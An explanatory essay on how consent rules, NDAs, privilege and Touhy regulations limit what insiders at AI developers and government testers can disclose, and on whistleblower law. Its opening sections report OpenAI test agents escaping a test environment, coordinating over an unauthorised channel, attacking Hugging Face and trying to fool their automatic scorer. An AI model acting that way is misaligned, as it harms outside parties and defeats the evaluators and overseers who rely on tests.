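# Restrictions on insiders' testimony and records, and AI safety whistleblowing

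## What insiders know, and the ways they can be stopped from telling it

A consent requirement is a rule or contract term that forbids insiders to testify, disclose information or produce records without the institution's approval. Insiders are current and former employees, contractors and officials who know things through their work that outsiders cannot see. Both government agencies and private companies use consent requirements. Many US federal agencies have Touhy regulations, named after a 1951 Supreme Court case, which bar staff from giving evidence in legal proceedings without the agency's approval. Among AI companies, the best-known dispute is over the exit agreements of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. In 2024 a departing researcher put nearly $2 million in equity at risk by refusing to promise never to criticise the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection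 Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

An institution that can decide whether its own people may speak can use that power to keep a lawsuit or an investigation orderly, by making sure that witnesses know the subject and do not reveal secrets irrelevant to the case. It can also use the power to hide its own mistakes, since the person who grants or refuses permission usually works for the institution whose conduct is in question. Whether the power protects proceedings or hides faults depends a good deal on who is asking, what they are asking for, and whether anyone else can overrule a refusal.

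### Why insiders matter at AI developers

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, run and test those models on their own computers before outsiders can use them. Often the only evidence of what goes wrong at that stage is in internal logs and the memories of staff. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents got out of the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, contained it and announced it on July 16. It had a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions, but its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said "We do not know which model powered the attacker's agents". OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on July 20, and OpenAI (2026) said so publicly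 the next day. The scale became public only on August 26, after outside researchers had examined OpenAI's internal records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reported that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated over a channel OpenAI never authorised, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

The records changed the explanation as well as the numbers. In July, OpenAI had said the agents were looking for the answers to their test. After reading the agents' transcripts, the researchers concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

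METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of AI systems, is a third-party evaluator, meaning an outside organisation that a developer lets test its models or examine its incidents. Everything it learned depended on OpenAI's permission. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, June 26 to July 13, and kept the right to redact any non-public information from what they published. Judging by METR's account, OpenAI was fairly generous within those limits. It invited the researchers back twice, gave them a fuller set of transcripts after they pointed out gaps, and, except where the published text notes otherwise, redacted nothing they considered important to their conclusions. But METR acknowledged in a footnote that, while drafting, it had been conscious that its work might discourage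 developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this had affected some of its judgment calls, though it stood by its substantive claims.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team had observed unauthorised messaging between agents and forbidden internet access in late May, about six weeks before the attack. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know about the improvised channel or understand what the messaging meant. Some employees therefore knew something their managers did not, and the outside researchers had no mandate to ask how that had happened. OpenAI's longer technical report, published the same day, omitted the instructions that OpenAI's researchers had given the agents, as Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

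METR has since listed what a proper outside investigation would have to establish. According to The Decoder, the list includes which models took part, which safeguards were active, whether the agents tried to deceive people, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. Answering all of these questions could take weeks or months. Every item concerns something that happened inside a developer, and an investigator can learn about it only through the developer's staff and files.

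### The engineer's case

Suppose an engineer at an American frontier developer is looking into a fault when she finds logs showing that a test agent entered an outside company's system. She finds no report of it, and nobody has told the other company or the authorities. This is a safety incident, an event in which an AI system caused or came close to causing serious harm, or escaped its developer's control. She cannot tell whether management has decided to keep quiet or has not understood what the logs mean. She signed a confidentiality agreement when she was hired.

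She might testify, which means answering questions under oath in a trial, deposition or hearing. She might volunteer information, for example by calling an official or writing to a journalist. Or she might produce records by handing over the logs. Her testimony depends on her memory and credibility, and her employer can contest both. The logs are much stronger evidence, but they belong to the company and may contain trade secrets, customers' data or a usable description of how the agent got in. Handing them over can therefore be wrong even when she is right to tell someone about the incident.

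It also matters whether the law compels her. A subpoena is a legally enforceable order to testify or to produce records, and someone who obeys one can tell an angry employer that she had no choice. Without a subpoena, whatever she does is voluntary and her contract matters much more. People usually testify under compulsion, though they can also volunteer, and they produce records both ways. But a subpoena has to name a recipient and a subject, and no court or committee has a reason to call her as long as nobody outside the company knows that the incident took place. Hugging Face at least knew that someone had broken in, whereas a victim that had noticed nothing would not know there was anything to ask about.

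An insider might speak to a court, a regulator, a legislature, a third-party evaluator or the press. These recipients differ in what they can demand and in what they can do with an answer.

A court can order an insider to testify only in a case that has already been filed. A regulator, including a state attorney general, can investigate before then. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in September 2026 and sued the company on November 16 over the Hugging Face attack. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reported his office's complaint that OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions, and said the office encouraged anyone with relevant information to get in touch. The state presumably appealed to volunteers as well because it did not expect to get everything by compelling the company.

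In October 2026, twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asking him to protect whistleblowers at his company, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). Unlike a subpoena, the letter was not binding. The November elections then gave Democrats majorities in both chambers and, from January, control of the committees that issue subpoenas. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes incoming committee chairs who have promised to investigate AI companies.

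An evaluator such as METR cannot compel anyone to disclose information. It sees what the developer agrees to show it, and employees may tell it only what the developer permits. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article carried under that title by the Hindustan Times, reports that Anthropic gave METR's staff "employee-like access" in autumn 2026. Anthropic told its own employees to share information with them, except for categories such as model architectures (the internal designs of its systems). Where such limits fall can affect whether an employee keeps their job. That same autumn, Anthropic's rival OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information, while the researchers said they were dismissed for putting safety first (Associated Press, 2026).

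Journalists cannot compel her either, but they can reach everyone at once, including the company the agent broke into and anyone who wants to repeat the break-in.

### Five restraints

Several things might stop the engineer from disclosing what they know, and people often lump them together as "confidentiality". They differ in who imposes them and who can remove them.

The consent requirement is the broadest restriction. A government agency imposes it by regulation, and a company by contract or staff policy. Insiders must stay silent, even about matters that are not especially secret, until an official or manager whom the institution has chosen gives permission, case by case. A rule in the engineer's staff handbook that only the legal department may authorise contact with officials would be a consent requirement, even if the handbook called it something else.

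A nondisclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract in which a person promises to keep an organisation's information confidential. The engineer signed one when she was hired. Her employer can release her from it, a court can decline to enforce it, and a legislature can pass a carve-out, which exempts certain disclosures, such as reports to a regulator. Many NDAs allow disclosure with the company's written permission, so they also work as consent requirements.

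Non-disparagement agreements are easy to confuse with NDAs because companies tend to put both into the same exit papers. The *Speak Out Act*, a 2022 U.S. statute that limits both kinds of clause in disputes over sexual harassment and assault, defines them separately. A nondisclosure clause stops the parties from disclosing or discussing conduct, a settlement or other information that the contract covers. A nondisparagement clause stops them from making "a negative statement about another party" that relates to the contract or the dispute. An NDA therefore stops covering a fact once the company has published it, but a non-disparagement agreement still restricts negative statements based on that fact. If the engineer had worked at OpenAI and left in September 2026 under an NDA alone, she could have repeated what the company had by then disclosed about the July attack. Under a broad non-disparagement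 agreement, she could not have added that the attack showed carelessness. The employer can waive this promise too, and courts and statutes can limit it.

Privilege is a legal right to withhold certain communications, such as those with a lawyer, even from a court. It exists whether or not anybody signed an agreement. The privilege that matters most here is the company's own attorney-client privilege. In *CFTC v. Weintraub* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court explained that a solvent company's management has the power to waive this privilege, and that the power passes to new management when control of the company changes. An engineer at the company cannot waive the privilege herself, even if she strongly feels that the public should know.

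Privilege covers less than many employees suppose. In the leading case, *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court held that it extends "only to communications and not to facts". If a company lawyer interviews the engineer about the logs, the conversation is privileged, but a court can still make her describe what she saw in them. The distinction does not give litigants access to the lawyer's side of the conversation. The law firm McGuireWoods complains in *Upjohn’s Potentially Ambiguous Statement Leads Another Litigant Astray* (2025) that litigants keep quoting *Upjohn* as if it did, citing a former deputy sheriff in Colorado who relied on it to seek the notes of the county lawyer who had investigated her claim. A developer that has its lawyers run the inquiry into an incident can thus keep much of the inquiry confidential, even though witnesses can still be questioned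 about the underlying events.

The court protective order is the only one of the five that comes from a judge. In American lawsuits the parties must give each other relevant evidence before trial, in a process called discovery, and the protective order forbids them to pass that evidence on. *Confidential Discovery* (Reagan, 2012), a guide for the federal courts' research and education agency, the Federal Judicial Center, sets out the conditions. Whoever wants the secrecy must show good cause, meaning a specific and serious injury from disclosure. Embarrassment is rarely enough for a business, which must show that the embarrassment would significantly harm its competitive and financial position. Even if both sides agree on a draft, it has no force until the judge issues it. The judge can later change or lift the order, and outsiders, including news organisations, can ask to intervene in the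 case to argue for that.

A protective order also cannot stop a party from disclosing what it learned outside discovery. If the outside company sued the engineer's employer and obtained the logs in discovery, an order might forbid it to publish them, but it could still publish what its own security team had found, as Hugging Face did in July. The order also would not cover what the engineer learned on the job, which falls under her NDA. An NDA can keep the same log file secret as a protective order, but the developer can get one with just the engineer's signature on her first day, without having to persuade someone who has no stake in the matter.

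### May she speak?

These are roughly the answers under American law for an engineer who has signed an ordinary NDA and does not have her employer's permission.

| Recipient | Testify under subpoena | Volunteer what she knows | Hand over the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court | Yes, and she must, apart from privileged communications | Risky without a subpoena, unless a statute exempts her | Yes, if a subpoena covers records in her control |
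| Regulator | Yes, if the regulator has subpoena power | Often, if a statute covers her job and the danger she reports | Sometimes; much depends on what she takes and how |
| Legislature | Generally yes, if a committee subpoenas her | Uncertain; it depends on whether a statute covers reports to legislators | Generally yes under subpoena, otherwise uncertain |
| Third-party evaluator | Does not arise | Only what the developer has agreed to share | Only what the developer has agreed to share |
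| Press | Does not arise | Rarely, while the facts are unpublished | Almost never |

The table mostly shows whether an insider would break a promise or a rule by speaking. Whether she can speak and keep her job is a separate question. It depends on whether the law treats what she says as a protected disclosure, one for which it forbids retaliation such as dismissal, demotion or a lawsuit. For example, a witness who obeys a subpoena has broken no promise, but her employer may still find a reason to let her go.

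American law is changing fastest on information that insiders volunteer to regulators, and this is also where the engineer would most need to check whom and what the law protects. California's AI safety law includes whistleblower provisions, but late amendments narrowed the group of employees they cover, as Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. A federal bill to protect AI employees who report dangers was still pending in early November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Ordinary whistleblower laws, as Sayidali and colleagues point out, protect people who report violations of the law, and some of the dangers AI employees worry about are not yet illegal. The engineer, with logs of a break-in, can at least point to a possible breach of computer-crime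 law, but a colleague who reports only that the next model looks capable of something worse may have no violation to point to.

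## Government rules that require approval before officials testify

The engineer is restricted mostly by a contract, but a federal employee who tests the same company's models is restricted by a regulation, whether or not she signed anything. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation does this testing. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). When a party to a lawsuit wants testimony from one of the centre's testers, Commerce's lawyers decide whether the tester may give it. Federal agencies trace this power to a court case involving a gangster.

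### Touhy v. Ragen

Roger Touhy, whom Fraser (2013) calls a notorious gangster, was in an Illinois state prison when he filed for habeas corpus, asking a court to examine whether his detention was lawful. He claimed that fraud had led to his conviction and believed that FBI records would prove it. The federal district court subpoenaed the records from George McSwain, the agent in charge of the FBI's Chicago office.

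A standing Justice Department order, No. 3229, made all the department's files confidential, including the FBI's, and forbade staff to release them without approval from the attorney general or one of his senior deputies. An employee who received a subpoena for files had to go to court and "respectfully decline" to produce them. McSwain did so, and the judge held him in contempt and ordered him into custody until he obeyed.

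A 1947 supplement to the order allowed for a compromise. An employee could tell the judge that the papers were available and that the court could examine them to decide whether they mattered to the case and whether the public interest favoured disclosure. The opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States ex rel. Touhy v. Ragen* (1951) mentions signs that the government's lawyer was willing to show the papers to the judge alone, and that the judge would not accept them on those terms. Nobody asked McSwain whether he would submit them for that limited purpose. Because the judge had demanded all the papers, the higher courts only had to consider a refusal to hand over everything.

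Justice Stanley Reed, writing for the Court, held that a department head may take away his subordinates' power to release official papers, and that McSwain had properly refused. Reed reasoned that a department's files hold so many kinds of information, and careless disclosure could do so much harm, that someone at the centre has to decide which subpoenas to obey willingly and which to challenge. He relied on *Boske v. Comingore* (1900), in which a tax collector had declined to produce a distiller's reports because Treasury regulations forbade him to.

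The Court did not decide whether the attorney general could also refuse, because he had not been personally served with the subpoena and had not appeared before the trial court. Justice Felix Frankfurter joined the opinion only on the understanding that this question stayed open. He warned that an attorney general could forbid every subordinate within a court's reach to produce a document, then argue that the court had no procedure for reaching him. Allowing both, Frankfurter wrote, would be "a fox-hunting theory of justice that ought to make Bentham's skeleton rattle". Jeremy Bentham, the English legal reformer, had ridiculed rules of evidence that treated a trial as a sport.

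*Touhy* therefore protects an employee who withholds evidence on the agency's orders, but it does not settle whether the agency itself must produce that evidence. Agencies tend to cite the case as if it did more. The Commerce and Interior departments both cite it in their regulations, next to the sentences that tell staff not to testify.

### The statute behind the rules

Order No. 3229 rested on a statute that is now section 301 of title 5 of the U.S. Code. The statute lets the head of a department make regulations for running the department, for the conduct of its employees, and for the custody, use and preservation of its records. In 1958 Congress added a second sentence, still in the U.S. Code's *Departmental regulations*, under which the section "does not authorize withholding information from the public" or limiting the public's access to records. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979),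 the U.S. Supreme Court called section 301 a "housekeeping statute".

An agency can use section 301 to decide which office handles a subpoena and who must approve the answer. Section 301 is a much weaker basis for keeping the answer secret, which would normally require separate grounds, such as a privilege, a confidentiality statute, or an objection that the request is irrelevant or too burdensome. *DOJ Personnel As Witnesses*, a chapter of the Justice Department's internal manual, states that the department's regulations create no new privileges and do not displace the ordinary duty to provide evidence in federal lawsuits. Other departments' regulations include grounds for refusal that correspond to no privilege, and Commerce's include several.

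### Commerce's procedure, step by step

The Commerce regulation is in Part 15 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Its current version took effect on January 4, 2022, and nobody had commented on the draft, according to the Federal Register (2022). The central section was still in force and unchanged in July 2026, according to *Demand for testimony or production of documents* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the code.

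The regulation covers anything a person learned while working for the department. It applies to subpoenas and to informal requests from lawyers or investigators, whether a lawsuit is under way or reasonably expected. It therefore applies to a NIST tester who takes a phone call from a lawyer preparing a case.

Anyone who wants evidence must send a written demand at least 30 days in advance, with a sworn declaration if possible. The demand must identify the case, explain why the evidence is relevant, and show that it is not reasonably available from anyone else. A demand for testimony must also summarise what the witness would say and show that no document, including any the opposing party would have to hand over, could be used instead.

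An employee who receives a demand must not respond to it. She must immediately notify the department's lawyers and give them a copy. The department's general counsel (its chief lawyer) or the senior lawyer of the bureau concerned decides whether she may comply.

Approval depends on whether disclosure is in the department's interests. The regulation lists considerations that a judge would recognise, such as privilege, the rules of procedure and the need to avoid denying a party's constitutional or statutory rights. Under the regulation, counsel should also consider the department's own convenience and reputation, including staff time, the appearance of favouring one litigant, the risk that people will mistake an employee's opinion for official policy, and whether the testimony would draw the department into controversies unrelated to its mission.

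A second list sets out when officials will not disclose information. Some of the circumstances are conventional, such as when disclosure would reveal classified information or an informant's identity. Two others could matter a great deal for AI testing. The first is when disclosure would improperly reveal trade secrets, or information covered by a nondisclosure agreement, without authorised consent. A developer that gives the testing centre a model under such an agreement therefore gains some control over what a government witness can later reveal about it. The second is when testimony would involve scientific or expert opinion on research that is "controversial or contrary to Department policy". A finding that a popular model can help someone attack a power grid might well count as controversial, particularly if the government at the time wants the model sold.

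Even an employee with permission can testify only to facts within her personal knowledge that are not classified, privileged or otherwise protected. Current staff may give expert opinions about the department's work only on behalf of the United States or a party that the Justice Department represents. The general counsel can allow other expert testimony in exceptional circumstances, but only if it will not be adverse to the interests of the department or the United States, so a scientist whose opinion embarrasses the department cannot qualify.

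If counsel decides against disclosure, the department first tries to have the subpoena withdrawn or narrowed. For documents, it then sends the court a letter of objection. For testimony, it tries to get a Justice Department lawyer for the employee and asks the court to modify or quash (cancel) the subpoena. If there is no time for that, the employee goes to court. If no lawyer can appear for her, she hands over a copy of the regulation and explains that counsel has advised her not to testify. If the judge orders her to comply anyway, she must "respectfully decline", as McSwain did in almost the same words.

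The Justice Department handles that last step more cautiously. Its local chief prosecutors can decline to authorise testimony and ask a court to quash a subpoena. Once a federal court has issued a final order to produce the evidence, the deputy or associate attorney general, or the attorney general, must decide whether to defy it. Refusing a court's demand is "an extraordinary act", according to the department's manual. Commerce's regulation doesn't provide for a second, higher-level decision after a judge has ruled, so an employee could end up defying a court because of a decision counsel made before the judge had heard any argument.

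In *In re Bankers Trust* (1995), the Sixth Circuit doubted that section 301 reaches that far, holding that Congress had not authorized the Federal Reserve to make regulations directing a party to disobey a court order. That case concerned a private bank holding the regulator's confidential papers, so a government employee in McSwain's position has more protection than the bank had.

### Interior's general policy of refusal

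The Interior Department's *Legal Process* rules start from a presumption against testimony, whereas Commerce's regulation has no presumption either way. Interior's general policy is "not to allow its employees to testify or to produce Department records", with or without a subpoena. The department will consider a written request, but it provides neither testimony nor records to someone who fails to follow its requirements. One of its criteria is avoiding "the negative cumulative effect of granting similar requests", so it can refuse a reasonable request because too many other people might make similar ones. The Justice Department, by contrast, tells its lawyers that it generally favours cooperation when litigants want its employees' evidence.

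Interior's default is stricter than Commerce's, but its rules cover fewer cases. They do not apply to criminal proceedings in federal, state or tribal courts, to federal administrative proceedings, or to federal civil suits in which the United States is a party. They mostly affect private litigants who want a government scientist or land manager to testify in a dispute to which the government is not a party. A default of refusal is easier to understand in such cases, because thousands of these disputes could otherwise take the department's staff away from their work.

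### Former staff, government lawsuits and Congress

The obligation continues after officials leave the government. Commerce, Interior and Justice all define "employee" to include former employees, at least for what they learned on the job. Commerce lets former staff give expert testimony in private lawsuits if they first consult the department's lawyers, avoid non-public information about particular matters they worked on, and comply with the ethics rules for former officials. A former Commerce employee who tested AI models could therefore explain to a jury how people measure a model's hacking ability, but she would need approval to describe an unpublished test she ran.

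It is debatable how firmly the approval rule binds former staff. Section 301 authorises regulations for "the conduct of its employees", and someone who has resigned can reasonably argue that she is no longer an employee. An agency also cannot discipline someone who no longer works there, although criminal laws on classified information and trade secrets still apply to her. The department has a stronger claim to its records, because the statute covers them directly.

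The case for a special approval procedure is weaker when the government is a party to the lawsuit, because discovery already requires it to share evidence with the other side. The Commerce Department's regulation does not apply if Commerce is a party. If another part of the federal government is the party, a private litigant must still send Commerce a written demand, and Commerce works out its response with the Justice Department under the ordinary rules of discovery. In such cases, current Commerce staff can appear as expert witnesses only for the government.

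Judges still give officials some protection in such cases. They are reluctant to let litigants question the highest-ranking officials under oath without exceptional circumstances. In a suit over the dismantling of the U.S. Agency for International Development, the government relied on that doctrine to try to stop the questioning of Elon Musk and others. Law & Crime's *Judge says Trump admin officials must answer questions under oath* reports that Judge Theodore Chuang rejected the argument. He doubted that they ranked high enough, noted that Musk had left the government, and found exceptional circumstances in any case. Under a Touhy regulation, by contrast, the department itself first decides whether an official may testify.

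These rules do not apply to Congress. The Commerce Department exempts subpoenas from Congress, special prosecutors, and inspectors general, who are federal agencies' internal watchdogs. The Interior Department exempts congressional requests as well as subpoenas. An agency lawyer cannot turn a committee away merely because it skipped the Touhy procedure, but the exemption does not oblige a department to cooperate, since a president can still claim executive privilege.

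### Who can overrule a refusal

A private litigant whose request fails can go to federal court. How much she can get there depends on the circuit, because the courts of appeals disagree about what a judge is reviewing.

In *COMSAT Corp. v. National Science Foundation* (1999), the Fourth Circuit, which covers Maryland and Virginia among other states, treated an agency's refusal to allow testimony as an ordinary administrative decision. On that view, a litigant can challenge the refusal only through the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute people use to challenge federal agencies' decisions. The judge asks whether the agency acted arbitrarily. The refusal stands if the agency considered the relevant factors and gave a sensible explanation, even if the judge would have decided differently.

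The appeals court for Washington, D.C., took a different view in *Watts v. SEC* (2007). It held that judges in federal cases should apply the ordinary rules for subpoenaing people who are not parties to the lawsuit. The judge weighs the litigant's need for the evidence against the burden on the agency, and decides any claims of privilege. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, had already applied the ordinary discovery rules in *Exxon Shipping Co. v. U.S. Department of the Interior* (1994), and had rejected the argument that section 301 allowed the government to withhold its employees' testimony.

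The difference matters most when the agency's reasons are legitimate but weak. An explanation such as "our scientists are busy and we prefer not to take sides" would often survive if the judge could ask only whether the refusal was arbitrary, but it would be less likely to survive if the judge could weigh the inconvenience of a three-hour deposition against an injured person's need for the only witness. In its manual, the Justice Department advises government lawyers to argue for the deferential standard wherever precedent allows.

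State courts usually cannot compel federal employees to testify. Under the principle of sovereign immunity, nobody can sue or command the federal government without its consent, and Congress has not consented to subpoenas from state judges. According to the Justice Department's account of the cases, its lawyers should move a dispute over a state subpoena to federal court if they cannot settle it. The immunity still applies there, so the federal judge cannot enforce the subpoena either, and the litigant has to start a separate federal suit under the Administrative Procedure Act. The department has an interest in this reading, but it can cite decisions from the Fourth, Seventh and Ninth Circuits to support it.

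A dispute in Minnesota shows how these rules can affect a state's investigation of federal conduct. In January 2026, federal immigration agents shot three people in Minneapolis, killing Renee Good and Alex Pretti. Local prosecutors demanded evidence from the federal government under its Touhy regulations. According to the Hennepin County Attorney's Office (2026), the immigration agency refused in writing to supply any of the evidence requested in Good's case, other deadlines passed without an answer, and the county and state sued in federal court on March 24.

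CBS News' *Feds stopped sharing evidence in Good, Pretti killings after July announcement* reports that federal officials handed over hard drives and Good's car in the summer, then stopped after the county attorney announced it publicly. State officials say the federal prosecutor in Minnesota told the county attorney in September that sharing was on hold indefinitely "in light of challenges with D.C." The Justice Department replied in October that the state had not been blocked from bringing charges, noting that the county had already charged an agent in the third, non-fatal shooting. It also argued that its Touhy regulations apply only once a court case or similar proceeding is under way, and that the Administrative Procedure Act does not let courts review its decision to withhold evidence because that decision is discretionary.

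The second argument has wider consequences. A state court cannot order the evidence produced, so if a federal court could not review the refusal, the agency whose officers fired the shots would ultimately decide whether state investigators saw the evidence. The parties were still arguing about this in late October 2026. Commerce would have a weaker case on the first argument, because its regulation expressly covers investigations and proceedings that are reasonably anticipated.

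Meanwhile, a federal court obtained some of the same evidence through a criminal case. The agent who shot Good had been the victim in an earlier assault case, and in April a federal judge in that case ordered the government to hand over material on the shooting for the court to review before sentencing. When the government supplied only part of it, a magistrate judge gave it two weeks to explain the gaps, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge gives federal government 2 weeks to explain incomplete Renee Good shooting*. Nobody had to file a separate lawsuit to request the material, because the government was already a party to the case as the prosecutor.

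### Laws that outrank the regulation

A Touhy regulation governs how an employee responds to requests for evidence in legal proceedings. It does not cover everything she might disclose on her own initiative, and several federal laws protect such disclosures.

The most important protection is the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, which forbids agencies to punish most civilian employees for disclosing information that they reasonably believe shows a violation of law, gross mismanagement, a gross waste of funds, an abuse of authority, or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The last category is especially important for AI, because an employee does not need to show that anyone broke a law. An engineer at a private company who knows only that the next model looks capable of serious harm would be in a better legal position if she worked for the government.

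The act can protect a disclosure to a journalist because it does not limit protection to reports made through official channels. It does not protect a public disclosure that is "specifically prohibited by law", or one that reveals information an executive order requires to be kept secret for national defence or foreign affairs. The first exception gives agencies an incentive to write secrecy regulations and claim that they count as law.

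The Supreme Court ruled out that possibility in *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015). Robert MacLean was a federal air marshal, an armed officer who travels on passenger flights. In 2003, shortly after a briefing about a possible hijacking plot, he learned that the Transportation Security Administration was cancelling marshals' overnight missions to save on hotel costs, and he told a reporter. The agency later identified him as the source and dismissed him for disclosing sensitive security information, which its regulations prohibited. The Court held, seven to two, that "law" in this exception means a statute, not a regulation. The statute behind the regulation did not qualify either, because it only told the agency to write rules.

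Touhy rules are likewise only regulations, so Commerce could not defeat a tester's whistleblower claim by citing Part 15 alone. It might have more success with the Trade Secrets Act, a criminal statute that forbids federal employees to release companies' confidential business information without legal authorisation. Much of what a developer gives a government tester could fall under that Act. The tester would be safer going to an inspector general or to the Office of Special Counsel, the federal agency that investigates reprisals against whistleblowers, because the exception for disclosures prohibited by law does not apply to reports made there.

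Section 7211 of title 5, which dates from 1912, bars anyone from interfering with federal employees' right to petition Congress or to give information to a committee or an individual member. The section contains no penalty and no complaint procedure, so an employee who is punished for exercising this right generally has to seek a remedy under the whistleblower act.

Since 2012, Congress has also barred federal agencies from enforcing a nondisclosure policy, form or agreement unless it contains a prescribed statement that it does not override employees' rights to communicate with Congress, report to an inspector general or use other whistleblower protections. Private employers have no general federal duty to include such a broad statement.

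These statutes mostly protect people who volunteer, but the First Amendment can protect people who are compelled to testify. Edward Lane, the plaintiff in *Lane v. Franks* (2014), ran a programme for young people at a public college in Alabama. He dismissed a state legislator after finding that she was on the payroll but doing no work. He later testified about it under subpoena, and the college's president then dismissed him. The Supreme Court held unanimously that the First Amendment protected Lane's truthful testimony, given under oath and outside his ordinary duties, even though he had learned the facts at work. The president did not have to pay damages personally, because the law had not been clear enough when he acted.

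*Lane* helps a government witness less than it might seem to, because no rule required Lane to get approval before testifying, and the Court noted that nobody had accused him of unnecessarily disclosing confidential or privileged information. A federal employee who testified after her department had told her not to would be asking a court to extend *Lane*. She would have a serious argument, because otherwise an agency could order silence and then punish truthful testimony, but the government could answer that she had ignored a lawful procedure.

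### European and British officials

The European Union requires permission more explicitly than any American statute does. Article 19 of the EU Staff Regulations forbids officials to disclose in legal proceedings, on any grounds, what they know through their duties unless their institution permits it. The rule still applies after they leave. It would bind staff at the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable general-purpose models, including the many staff on temporary or other contracts, because the separate rules for such staff extend the article to them.

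However, the article is more favorable to litigants than Interior's regulation. The institution can refuse permission only if the interests of the Union require it and the refusal would not expose the official to criminal consequences. The official also needs no permission to testify before the EU's Court of Justice or a disciplinary board in a matter concerning EU staff. An AI Office employee summoned by a court in Dublin would therefore start with a presumption that she may testify, and she would be less likely than McSwain to face jail for obeying her employer.

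In Europe, too, a court can review the institution's refusal. In *Zwartveld* (1990), a Dutch judge investigating fraud at a fish market wanted the Commission's inspection reports and its inspectors as witnesses. The Commission refused. The Court of Justice ordered it to provide the reports and let the inspectors testify, unless it could convince the Court that it had pressing reasons not to. American law has no equally direct answer to the question Reed left open about the attorney general.

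Rules on permission to disclose information in court are separate from whistleblowing rules. EU officials must report serious wrongdoing internally or to the EU's anti-fraud office. If they have done so and allowed a reasonable time for action, the Staff Regulations protect them when they go to the European Parliament, the European Ombudsman and certain other EU bodies. This protection does not cover disclosures to journalists, so an EU official who went to a journalist, as MacLean did, would have had a weaker claim.

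Britain's best-known restriction covers testimony to Parliament, whereas the American regulations yield to Congress. Under the Cabinet Office's guidance on giving evidence to select committees, usually called the Osmotherly Rules after the civil servant who drafted an early version, civil servants speak on behalf of their ministers and under their directions. Ministers normally decide which official appears. The UK's AI Security Institute is part of a government department, so if a committee asked one of its testers about a dangerous result, she could say only what the minister was prepared to have her say under this guidance. Parliament has never agreed to be bound by the guidance, and a committee can insist on summoning a particular person, but that person would still be under the minister's instructions about how to answer.

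British courts are in a stronger position because judges can inspect documents that a minister wants to withhold and decide for themselves whether the public interest requires secrecy. The House of Lords had treated a minister's objection to producing documents as conclusive in *Duncan v. Cammell, Laird & Co.* (1942), which the opinion in *Touhy* cited, but it abandoned that position in *Conway v. Rimmer* (1968).

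### A government tester receives a subpoena

Suppose a tester at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation finds that an unreleased model can break into hospital networks with little human help. She reports this to the developer by phone, and the developer releases the model anyway. A few months later, someone uses it to shut down a hospital's computers. The hospital sues the developer in federal court and subpoenas the tester to help prove that the company knew what the model could do.

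The tester forwards the subpoena to Commerce's lawyers and does not speak to the hospital's. The hospital has to submit a written demand. The developer probably has a copy of the test report, so Commerce can tell the hospital to get it from the company through discovery. A sensible lawyer would therefore ask about the tester's telephone call with the company. If nobody recorded the call, no document can replace her memory of what she told the company and how it reacted.

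The lawyer should also ask for facts the tester observed, for example that the model succeeded in fourteen of twenty attempts, rather than for an opinion that it was too dangerous to release. Commerce allows its current staff to give such opinions in private lawsuits only in exceptional circumstances. This makes testimony about model tests awkward, because a raw success rate can mean very little to a jury until somebody who understands the test explains it. The hospital could hire an outside expert to do that, if it can first get the number into evidence.

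Commerce's lawyers might reasonably worry that testimony would reveal a trade secret in the test method, or that developers would be less willing to submit models if testers might later testify against them. They might also worry that the testimony would embarrass the department because it knew about the danger and did not make it public. The regulation lets them consider all of these concerns and does not require them to separate embarrassment from the other two.

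If they refuse, the standard a court applies may depend on where the deposition is set. NIST's main campus is in Maryland, where the Fourth Circuit's deferential standard applies. But a federal subpoena can usually require a witness to attend anywhere within 100 miles of where she works, and Washington is well within that distance. The hospital could name an office in Washington for the deposition and try to bring any dispute before a court that applies the ordinary subpoena rules. If the hospital had sued in state court, it would have to bring a separate federal case against Commerce to seek the testimony.

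If the federal judge orders her to answer, Commerce's regulation still requires her to decline, and *Touhy* gives her a good defence against contempt. The hospital's better course is to pursue the officials who made the decision, since the Supreme Court has never held that they can refuse. If she answers anyway and is dismissed, she can invoke *Lane* and the whistleblower act, but the Supreme Court has not considered either on facts like these. Disclosing the developer's confidential information could also expose her to criminal penalties under the Trade Secrets Act, because neither pressure from the judge nor her own good intentions would necessarily count as authorisation.

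It would have been safer for her to take the result to Commerce's inspector general or a member of Congress on the day she saw it. She could have done so without asking the general counsel, but neither recipient would have had to warn the hospital.

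## Confidentiality agreements at AI developers and their legal limits

*Touhy* shields government employees from contempt when they withhold evidence on their agency's orders, but a private company cannot shield its staff in this way. If a court subpoenas an engineer at an AI developer, her employer can only object as any litigant can. The company's power over her comes from contracts and staff policies.

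### How a company enforces silence

Dismissal is the quickest penalty, but a company can use it only against current employees. Most American employees work at will, meaning that an employer may dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid, without having to prove that they broke an agreement.

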